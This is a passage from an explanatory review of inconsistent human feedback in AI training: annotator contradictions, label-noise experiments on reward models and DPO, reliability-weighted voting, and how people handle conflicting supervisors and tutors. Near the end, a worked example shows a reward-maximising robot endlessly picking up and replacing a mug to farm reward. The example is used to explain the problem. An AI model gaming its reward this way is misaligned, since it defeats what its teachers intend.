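The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. This larger pool probably includes very different responses to similar prompts, which can deserve different scores. The median annotator's 56.4% is much closer to 54.9% than to 19.9%, so it may also count such responses as inconsistent.

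### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One annotator rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues call this a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when a survey repeated the same political question. The researchers sorted all 44 cases into four types:

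| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about geocaching, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or carelessness | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
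| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases can't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers selected only cases that differed by at least 15 points. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers used the type of content to decide whether anyone could have an opinion, and then all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they are interpreting ratings and can't observe what people were thinking.

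Non-attitudes about a message like "Hello" matter little, because even consistent ratings of it wouldn't teach a chatbot much about human values. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. The PluriHarms pairs are more worrying. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On average, people rated the first wording 15 points higher. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the two averages were only one point apart, even though 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points. Averaging over many people would remove the inconsistency in the app ratings, but not the effect of wording on the reactor ratings.

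*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested more directly how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. Four times each, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, and often praised the response they had just rejected. They may still have had a preference but forgotten which response was which, since they could no longer see both. Some explanations matched the original choice even though the person reported nothing. But the result suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to check whether they hold them.

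### Four tests and what they miss

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests for annotators. Each compares ratings that should match if the person has a stable preference:

| Test | What changes between the ratings | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which response comes first | Picking an acceptable answer with little thought |
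| Cross-item | The item, but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or an unsettled one |

The score for each of the first three is the share of repeated items on which the person gave the same rating, or one within a set margin such as 15 points. The fourth measures how strongly the person's ratings of related items correlate.

The temporal test can be cheap. The researchers suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that only catches extreme cases. With 20 repeats, someone who agrees with themselves 75% of the time could look either excellent or little better than random, because the estimate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

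None of the four tests can detect when annotators understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can pass, and the developer would then mistake a vague instruction for a difference in values. To detect these misunderstandings, the researchers recommend interviewing annotators or checking statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. The tests also can't detect when a stable answer is wrong, such as that of the robot teacher who always names the wrong box.

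### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency here, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

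A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all themes. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, because it is associated with more lenient judgements.

But this ratio doesn't measure self-contradiction, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts on similar topics. A rater who gives 10 to a researcher's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, yet these scores raise the ratio. The same rater would look more consistent by giving 95 to anything that mentions self-harm.

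Two of the reported figures also need correcting. To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% roughly matches the sum of the two, but only the first result measures the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. The abstract also says that this filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

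Ghafouri and colleagues answer several other readings of their results:

- Annotators may just be inattentive. The reply is that people who pass attention checks also contradict themselves, and that the problem depends on content and wording. This is fair, though inattention could still explain many individual cases, including the greeting.
- Better statistical models of noise might be enough. They reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and a single noise setting can't separate the two.
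- Errors may average out in large datasets. They reply that lenient ratings and wording effects don't cancel. The reactor pair supports this, but the inconsistency ratio is weaker evidence.
- Testing may cost too much, to which they reply that a small set of repeats already helps.

They also concede that human ratings may matter less as developers turn to rewards that a computer can check. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are across training data. Most importantly, they didn't train a model on filtered ratings, so they can't say whether filtering would improve the model.

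### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Other researchers have reversed preference labels on purpose and measured the damage. The formula for reward models predicts what should happen. If response A is clearly better but a random share ε of the labels say otherwise, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The better response's lead shrinks from 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong to 0.85 at 30% and 0 at 50%.

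Wu tested reward models trained on a public set of human preferences with some of the labels reversed. With 10% of labels reversed, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and a small model remained above 61% accurate with 30% reversed. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at 16% wrong labels for the small model and at 33% for a larger one. Developers who check only accuracy could therefore miss this effect.

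The smaller gap made the reward models less useful for choosing responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The more labels had been reversed, the less this improved the responses, and with 50% reversed it was no better than picking at random. However, Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, which already contained human errors.

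Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared DPO with GAPO, a method designed to be more robust. The table shows how often the trained model still favoured the response that people preferred, where guessing would give 50%:

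| Labels reversed | DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Random errors in 20% of the labels barely reduced the performance of direct preference optimization (DPO). When the errors depended on the length of the responses, 10% were enough to bring it close to guessing. Errors tied to length do more harm because the model can learn them as a simple false rule, while random errors have no pattern to learn.

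*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that standard DPO deteriorates quickly when the chance of a wrong label depends on the example, while more robust methods hold up moderately well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, some of which were right by luck. A reward model scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark with a quarter of its labels randomised, 0.76 with half and 0.53, close to chance, with all of them. Its scores on safety questions stayed high unless every label was random, perhaps because those preferences were clearer.

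Errors on close calls are especially concerning because people are least consistent there. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This test was harsher than real life, since annotators torn between two responses would still judge many of the pairs correctly. Errors on close calls also aren't always the most harmful kind, as simulated robots sometimes learned better with mistakes on similar clips than with random mistakes.

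*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested a different kind of label, one that records which of two preferences is stronger. Reversing half of these labels made the trained models' responses worse, but one version became slightly more accurate at predicting the original preferences, so accuracy was again a poor measure of the damage.

If the error rate is known, training can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that replaces the usual loss L with

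$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where L′ is the loss with the two responses swapped. On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given. But at ε = 0.4 the correction divides by 0.2, so it also magnifies chance fluctuations fivefold, and at 0.5 it breaks down. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it would not remove errors tied to length.

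### Weighting votes by the annotators' reliability

When several people rate the same pair of responses, A and B, a developer can compare their ratings. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. Each rater votes for A, B or a tie, and the method assumes that one of these three is the true answer for each pair.

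1. It keeps a table for each annotator, M, showing how often they give each vote when each answer is true. Someone who avoids taking sides, for example, would often vote "tie" when A is really better.
2. It estimates the probability of each true answer t from everyone's votes:

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j M^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here y_j is annotator j's vote and π_t is how common answer t is overall.

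3. It updates the tables using these probable answers, and repeats both calculations until they settle.
4. It takes the most probable answer as the label and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie.
5. It gives each remaining comparison a weight based on how far reliable annotators agree, and multiplies the training loss by that weight.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time prefer A and one who is right 90% of the time prefers B. If ties are ignored and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the first two votes give odds of (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 in favor of A, and the third gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favor of B. The method therefore picks B with 9/(9 + 2.25) = 80% confidence, although most of the annotators preferred A.

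The weight starts from 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty of the vote in bits. With five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote has no uncertainty and gets a weight of 1. In a 3–2 vote the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so H is 0.97 and the weight is only 0.03. Huang and colleagues then rescale the weight s to

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

| Vote | 1 − H | Rescaled, λ = 1 | Rescaled, λ = 3 |
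|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the default λ = 1, this rescaling reduces the weight of a unanimous vote from about 34 times that of a 3–2 vote to 1.7 times. The researchers write in an appendix that they also normalise the result to between 0 and 1, but they don't explain how. If they stretch it so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.88 becomes 1, the weight of the 3–2 vote drops back to about 0.04.

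The weight can also conflict with the label. In the example with three annotators, the method assigns 80% confidence to B, but the reliability-weighted vote slightly favours A, by 57% to 43%. The comparison therefore gets an unscaled weight of only about 0.01, as if the annotators' expertise had not helped to decide between A and B.

Huang and colleagues added their method to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, using two small language models and two sets of human ratings. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 everyday instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult queries). The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are adjusted for length.

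| Model, ratings and method | AlpacaEval 2, without → with | Arena-Hard, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 → 38.30 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| Llama, MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29 | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| Qwen, MultiPref, DPO | 50.82 → 51.95 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen, MultiPref, SimPO | 73.09 → 80.05 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 → 40.32 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2, DPO | 44.34 → 46.42 | 74.8 → 76.9 |

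The adjusted AlpacaEval score rose in all twelve combinations, significantly in eight. The Arena-Hard score rose in ten, but significantly in only four, and fell in two. Some of the largest gains only made the drop caused by training smaller. Llama scored 36.9 on Arena-Hard before any of this training, and its improved score on the HelpSteer2 ratings was still 26.1. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all first ratings as coming from one person, all second ratings as coming from another, and so on.

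Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better labels and dropping ties. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the method without the weights still scored 37.48 on AlpacaEval and 45.4 on Arena-Hard, while the weights alone gave 35.77 and 42.5, about the same as ordinary DPO. Setting λ to 3, which makes the weights nearly equal, raised the AlpacaEval score to 39.08 but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 45.2. The method classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote. Dropping these ties left less training data, which accounts for nearly all of the reported 19% reduction in training time.

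A much simpler filter removed the 4% of MultiPref's ratings that annotators had marked as unsure or a guess. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of the full method's gain, but had less effect on AlpacaEval.

### Unpopular opinions and unstable ones

Assuming that every comparison has a true answer makes calculation easier, but the assumption is hard to defend for matters of taste or values. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that disagreement often reflects several plausible views and contains information that researchers should keep. Li and colleagues make the same case about harm in PluriHarms, where people who had experienced more online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and those with more education tended to rate them as less harmful. If a developer removes raters who disagree with the majority, the model may lose the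 views of people who have experienced a harm themselves.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization may treat annotators as unreliable when they consistently hold a minority preference. Suppose 70 annotators always prefer blunt medical advice and 30 always prefer gentle advice. Nobody contradicts themselves, but the method would probably rate the 30 as unreliable because it scores annotators by how well they match the others. Huang and colleagues reply that the "true" preference is a statistical summary and not meant to impose one correct answer. But training still uses it to label one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

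Checking whether each person agrees with themselves is a better reply, because all 100 annotators would pass that check. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that disagreement between people can be legitimate, and argue that a developer should first find out whether each person has a view to represent. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters probably wouldn't exclude a particular social group. Filtering by their inconsistency ratio could still exclude a viewpoint, because it removes the more lenient raters, some of whom may have been making careful distinctions.

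Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to distinguish subjective questions from ambiguous or difficult ones by measuring how often people disagree with each other and with themselves. If people disagree with each other but give the same answers when asked again, the question is probably subjective. If they also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. Two experts labelled the same texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels didn't match the pattern of agreement. The experts also disagreed with each other, in one task almost as much as would be expected by chance. The idea is sensible, but this small experiment doesn't support using it to decide whose ratings to keep.

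A rater who answers the same question differently each time may still be answering honestly. Someone who is torn between blunt and gentle advice may choose each half the time. Deleting both answers would make the question look more settled than it is, while repeating the question and recording an even split would show that the rater is torn.

### When a user contradicts a stored preference

A personal assistant serves one user, so it can compare a new correction with that user's earlier preferences, as PreCoMem and MindMemOS do. But a request that departs from an old preference doesn't always replace it. A user who once asked for explanations suited to a nurse may now want a general overview without having changed that preference.

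*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can tell when a stored preference should affect its answer. Two people who checked 400 of its situations agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied, so the distinction can be quite clear to people when they have a full description of the situation.

Real users often prefer that an assistant not use its notes at all. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses that drew on their stored memories with responses that didn't:

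| Instruction to the assistant | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected queries for which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use. They also found that automatic judges chose the responses with memory much more often than users did. A developer who relied on such judges could build an assistant that brings up old preferences more than people want.

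The repeat comparisons from the same study suggest that an assistant shouldn't rewrite its notes after one surprising choice. Suppose that 5% of preferences really change within three days, and that people pick the other response 32% of the time when their preference hasn't changed and 68% of the time when it has. A single opposite choice then means only about a 10% chance that the preference has changed. An explicit correction such as "stop using tables" is much stronger evidence, though the assistant may still have to ask whether it applies to every answer or only to this one.

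## Human teaching: who needs the expertise

Residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, usually work under several supervisors, and one may praise what another criticises. Dealing with such feedback seems to take expertise, but it isn't clear whether teachers need it to avoid contradictions or learners need it to resolve them. If teachers need it, a hospital should train its supervisors, but if learners do, new residents might do better with a single supervisor until they know enough to compare several.

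Research on human learners mostly concerns teachers who disagree with each other, whereas most of the agents described so far had one teacher. A medical resident whose two supervisors have different standards still has to decide how to treat the next patient, even though the supervisors do not strictly contradict each other.

### Good performers as teachers

Cruz and colleagues tested whether the best performer makes the best teacher, using the simulated robot that wipes a table. They let 100 agents learn the task without a teacher. An agent could finish by a short route through 23 states or a longer one through 31, and the agents differed mainly in which route they took. The researchers then examined one agent of each type:

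| Agent | Average reward per attempt | Unevenness of experience | Learners it advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-route specialist | 0.111 | 1,571 | Slightly better than learning alone |
| Long-route specialist | −0.178 | 1,629 | Not tested |
| All-rounder | −0.004 | 948 | Faster learning and more reward |

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of visit counts across states, so a low value means the agent had about equal experience with all parts of the task.

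The short-route specialist earned the most reward but never visited some of the states off its usual route. The all-rounder was the better teacher, although it earned almost no reward on average. A beginner strays from the best route, so it needs advice about states that a specialist rarely sees. Cruz and colleagues compare this to football, where a good player isn't necessarily a good coach, but they knew of no study that confirmed this in people. Only one agent of each type gave advice, so the result may partly reflect quirks of those two agents.

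This supports the idea that teachers need broad knowledge, but not that they need it to avoid contradictions, because an inexperienced teacher can give wrong advice consistently. The agents started with random Q-values, and the specialist still has those values for any state it never visited. If it recommends the action with the highest Q-value, it gives the same arbitrary advice in that state every time, and LUNAA's consistency factor would be at its maximum.

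### Experts who disagree

Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency in people either. The expert reader of Sumerian myths, for example, labelled the same segments differently a few months later.

Experts also disagree with each other, and more about some learners than others. *Gender Differences in Attending Physicians' Feedback to Residents* analysed 1,317 evaluations that 67 senior doctors wrote about 47 residents in emergency medicine. A closer analysis of the 35 residents with at least 15 comments found that struggling men received consistent feedback from different doctors about what needed work, while struggling women received discordant feedback. All the evaluators were senior doctors, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The comments described an ideal resident with many stereotypically masculine traits, so the doctors may have disagreed about how a woman should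 show them. This explanation is speculative, and the women's difficulties may also have varied more from shift to shift.

*Integrating EQUIP competency-based training into a university curriculum* (Ndeezi, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Makerere University in Uganda in which lecturers and hospital supervisors took a three-day course on assessing therapists' basic skills. They then watched clinical psychology students treat a pretend client for ten minutes and gave them feedback. The assessors had a common rating tool, but one student complained afterwards that different assessors gave different opinions, so "we do not know what is right". For example, an assessor told one student that he was laughing at the client, when he was apparently laughing with the client.

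This remark came from one student in one of two group discussions, which involved 15 students in all. The students seem to have been comparing notes on different role-plays, so the remark doesn't show that two assessors disagreed about the same performance. But the student sensibly proposed a clear benchmark that everyone must meet, rather than more experienced assessors.

Supervisors can also prevent some apparent contradictions by saying whether a trainee must improve to reach an acceptable standard, or whether they are only suggesting a variation on adequate work. Lefroy, Watling and colleagues (2015) recommend this to clinical supervisors in *Guidelines*, but only tentatively, because the evidence for it is limited. Suppose one surgeon approves of a resident's stitches and another says "I'd do those differently". If the second surgeon adds that the stitches are fine, the resident has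 no conflict to resolve.

Teachers seem to need skill in giving feedback as well as knowledge of the subject. The people who taught a robot what a "house" was understood the concept, but most chose uninformative examples.

### How residents reconcile conflicting feedback

For *Maybe it's the first time somebody's been honest with you*, Pardhan, Jones and Watling (2023) interviewed 18 residents about supervisors who give different feedback on work of the same quality. The researchers developed themes from the interviews as they went along, and stopped recruiting when they judged they had enough material to support the themes.

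The central theme was "reconciliation", meaning processing inconsistent feedback and deciding what to do with it. Residents talked to peers and mentors, watched how other supervisors reacted to their work, and reflected on how they had done. They gave more weight to supervisors they found credible, and their relationship with the supervisor also mattered. But they were reluctant to discard feedback, even when it clashed with earlier feedback or with their view of themselves.

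The paper's title suggests a good reason for this reluctance. Suppose four supervisors approve of a resident's work and a fifth says it isn't good enough. If supervisors are polite, they might approve of poor work 80% of the time, but criticise good work only 5% of the time. The probability of four approvals and one criticism, in a given order, is then

$$0.95^4 \times 0.05 \approx 0.041 \ \text{for good work, and} \quad 0.8^4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.082 \ \text{for poor work}$$

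If the work was equally likely to be good or poor beforehand, there is now a 67% chance that it is poor. The one criticism outweighs the four approvals because the approvals carry little information. Advise treats praise and criticism as equally reliable, so it would count three net votes in favour and wrongly rate the work as good.

Some residents do discard feedback that conflicts with the rest. In *Feedback that Lands*, one resident said they had disregarded feedback that "was not what anyone else told me." Another said they would be less likely to accept a poor assessment after a procedure that had gone well and left the patient comfortable.

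None of this shows whether residents choose the right feedback. Pardhan and colleagues asked about experiences, didn't measure learning, and had no comparison group of beginners or senior doctors. *Beyond receiving*, a review of research on how residents use feedback, found no studies of how accurately residents assess themselves or how this affects their learning. This research doesn't test whether experienced residents resolve conflicting feedback better, though it is plausible that they do.

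### When learners misjudge credibility

Lefroy and colleagues report that trainees may dismiss feedback they don't find credible, and that they examine criticism especially closely. Yet their guidelines list what determines credibility as an open research question.

Whether people trust feedback depends partly on whether it is welcome. *The future of feedback* surveyed managers about recent incidents at work. Those who had received negative feedback rated it as less accurate and the person who gave it as less qualified. They may sometimes have been right, since they knew about intentions and circumstances that an observer couldn't see. But a learner who trusts only pleasant feedback will always believe the praise when praise and criticism conflict.

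How well the teacher performs also matters. According to *An interpretive phenomenological analysis of formative feedback in anesthesia training*, residents resisted criticism from senior doctors they considered weak in the same area. Their resistance is understandable, but if the football comparison holds for people, a mediocre performer may still notice mistakes that a star never makes.

Trust should also depend on how well the supervisor knows the trainee's work. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 papers and concluded that fragmented working patterns harm learning between supervisors and trainees. They write that supervisors judge a new trainee first by stage of training and reputation, and only later by what they have seen the trainee do. A resident who changes supervisor every few days will therefore get many opinions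 from people who have seen little of their work.

Lipnevich, Lopera-Oquendo and colleagues (2025), in *Unheard and unused*, asked 200 students at a large American university why they had rejected feedback, and 185 gave reasons for rejecting feedback from an instructor. The most common reasons were that the feedback was inaccurate (161 remarks), that it was unclear (115), and that the student was already satisfied with the work or the grade (111). Negative emotions came next (68).

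The study counted feedback as "inaccurate" when students disagreed with it, when it made no sense to them, or when they thought their work needed no changes. It did not check whether the instructors were right, and it had no category for contradictory feedback. The study is good evidence that students waste feedback they don't understand, but it offers little evidence of what they do when two clear comments conflict.

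### Learning from sources that sometimes lie

Experimenters can control how often feedback is false. In the main experiment of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants never saw the real outcomes. Computerised sources reported whether they had won, and participants knew whether each source's reports were true 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Their bonus depended on their actual winnings.

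The researchers measured how strongly a report of a win or a loss affected whether people chose the same machine again. The last column compares this with a simple calculation of how much each source's reports are worth:

| Source tells the truth | Effect on repeating the choice | Relative to the truthful source | Ideal relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.41 | 100% | 100% |
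| 75% | 0.49 | 35% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 18% | 0% |

A truthful report of a win is three times as likely with the better machine as with the worse one. If the source lies a quarter of the time, it reports a win for 62.5% of choices of the better machine and 37.5% of choices of the worse one, which lowers the ratio to 1.67. The ideal weight is the logarithm of this ratio. This is a rough guide, because participants had to discover the payout rates themselves.

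People rightly learned more from more truthful sources, but they also learned from reports no better than a coin toss, which made their choices less accurate. They knew that the source lied half the time, but nobody had told them that this made its reports worthless. A simple agent using Advise avoids this mistake if its designer sets C to 0.5, because it then ignores the feedback, however much it receives.

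Reported wins from the two sources that sometimes lied changed people's choices, but reported losses had no detectable effect. People may have believed the wins and dismissed the losses as lies. A habit of repeating choices can produce a similar pattern, although it didn't seem to explain all of it. Participants also gave more weight to a report if it was likely to be true given what they had seen of that machine. This resembles the filter in *CANDERE-COACH*, which accepts feedback that fits its predictions.

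### Errors that people learn and errors they reject

Repeated false feedback affects people much as it affects agents. Homa and Blair, in *Category Generalization After Entrenched Versus Probabilistic Erroneous Feedback*, taught people to sort examples into categories but mislabeled some of them. When the same examples were repeated, people learned the wrong labels along with the right ones. When every example was new, their answers increasingly went against the wrong labels, apparently because they had learned what members of each category had in common.

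People in the second group also did somewhat better on a later test with new examples. But a similar experiment with only correct labels had given the same result, so this advantage probably came from seeing more varied examples. The results show more clearly that learners can acquire enough expertise during training to reject scattered errors, while an error that always comes with the same example looks to them like a fact about that example.

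Knowing the answer beforehand also protects people from false feedback, though not completely. In *Memory and truth*, people answered questions, received true or false feedback, and took a final test. On the final test, they got 95% of the questions they had first answered correctly right after true feedback and 87% after false feedback. For questions they had first answered wrongly, the figures were 42% and 3%. An agent that overwrites old advice with new would have lost every correct answer that received false feedback.

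### Whether prior knowledge protects learners

None of these experiments compared novices with established experts. Two studies of learning with artificial tutors come closer, because they recorded how much people already knew.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 people to four groups and had them solve 12 mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, with errors in none of it for one group, half of it for another and all of it for the third. The fourth group received no feedback.

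The groups whose feedback was always correct or always wrong both improved significantly, and by significantly more than the group without feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. People whose feedback was always wrong spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback. The researchers suggest that these people noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Mixed feedback may be harder to learn from because the learner has to check each piece separately, but the study's summary doesn't report a direct test of the half-wrong group against the other two feedback groups.

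People with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge didn't significantly change how the feedback affected their learning, so spotting an error and learning despite it may be different skills.

In *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025), Tiffany Li and collaborators found a more harmful effect. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and received a small bonus for reporting problems. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, and that their accuracy on practice problems affected by errors was 25 to 30%, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems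 for people whose chatbot made none.

Learners with less prior knowledge had larger drops in accuracy. This is the best evidence here that learners need expertise to cope with bad feedback, but the researchers didn't assign people to groups entirely at random, and some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them. The accuracy figures come from practice problems that people solved with the faulty chatbot available, so they don't measure how much the errors affected later learning.

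The interviews help explain why knowledge matters. Some participants checked the chatbot only when its answer conflicted with what they already believed. This consistency check fails for the same reason as a robot's. Beginners have little to compare the answer with, and those who start with a mistaken belief will accept an error that agrees with it.

### Praise as a message

The comparison between people and agents is weakest on what feedback means. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues contrast two ways of teaching with praise and blame. A teacher can use them as reinforcement, expecting the learner to repeat whatever brings rewards, or as communication, expecting the learner to work out what the teacher wants.

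Suppose a person gives a robot +1 for picking up a mug, +1 for carrying it to the right box and +1 for letting go. If the robot puts the mug back on the shelf, the person gives it −0.5. A learner that treats these numbers as messages understands that putting the mug back was wrong. One that only maximises reward discovers that it can pick up the mug and put it back for ever. With the sorting robot's discount factor of 0.98, the two plans are worth

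$$\underbrace{1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2}_{\text{deliver the mug}} \approx 2.9 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1 - 0.98 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.98^2}}_{\text{pick up and put back}} \approx 12.9$$

A person who meant each number as a comment on one action would be baffled by the result.

In an earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained a virtual animal by giving feedback either on isolated actions or while it learned over time. In both experiments, a model in which people use feedback to comment on actions explained their teaching better than one in which the learner maximises reward.

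People seem to expect much the same of punishment. In the experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, participants expected harmless punishments with a clear message to be as effective as harmful ones. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the learner could infer what the punishment was for. The experiments measured beliefs about punishment, not its effectiveness, but those beliefs matter for robots because people probably teach according to them.

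If a parent praises a child for putting a cup on the table one day and scolds them for it the next, the child can look for what changed or ask why. Perhaps the cup was full, or there was a laptop on the table. A robot that only keeps a running total of the feedback can't do either. It just subtracts the scolding from the praise.

Some parts of the parallel between people and learning agents therefore have much better evidence than others:

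| Claim | Evidence from people | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated errors are harder to reject than scattered ones | An experiment with wrong labels | Calculations and simulations |
| Knowledge of the task helps a learner cope with wrong feedback | Better at spotting errors; mixed results for learning | Simulations in which agents used the task's reward |
| A top performer can be a poor teacher | Plausible, but Cruz and colleagues knew of no study | One simulation |
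| Teachers expect learners to infer what they mean | Experiments with a virtual animal | Does not apply |
| Inferring intent resolves contradictions | Plausible; residents describe something similar | Inferring what silence meant sped up learning |

The last row is the most important for robot design and the least tested in people. Participants in the slot-machine experiment had about as little information as a simple agent does, with no tone of voice, no chance to ask and no teacher whose aims they could work out. They handled the unreliable sources worse than a correct calculation would have. This suggests that people's advantage with contradictory feedback comes mainly from information outside the record, and that a robot would gain more from a way to ask what changed than from a better formula for counting verdicts.
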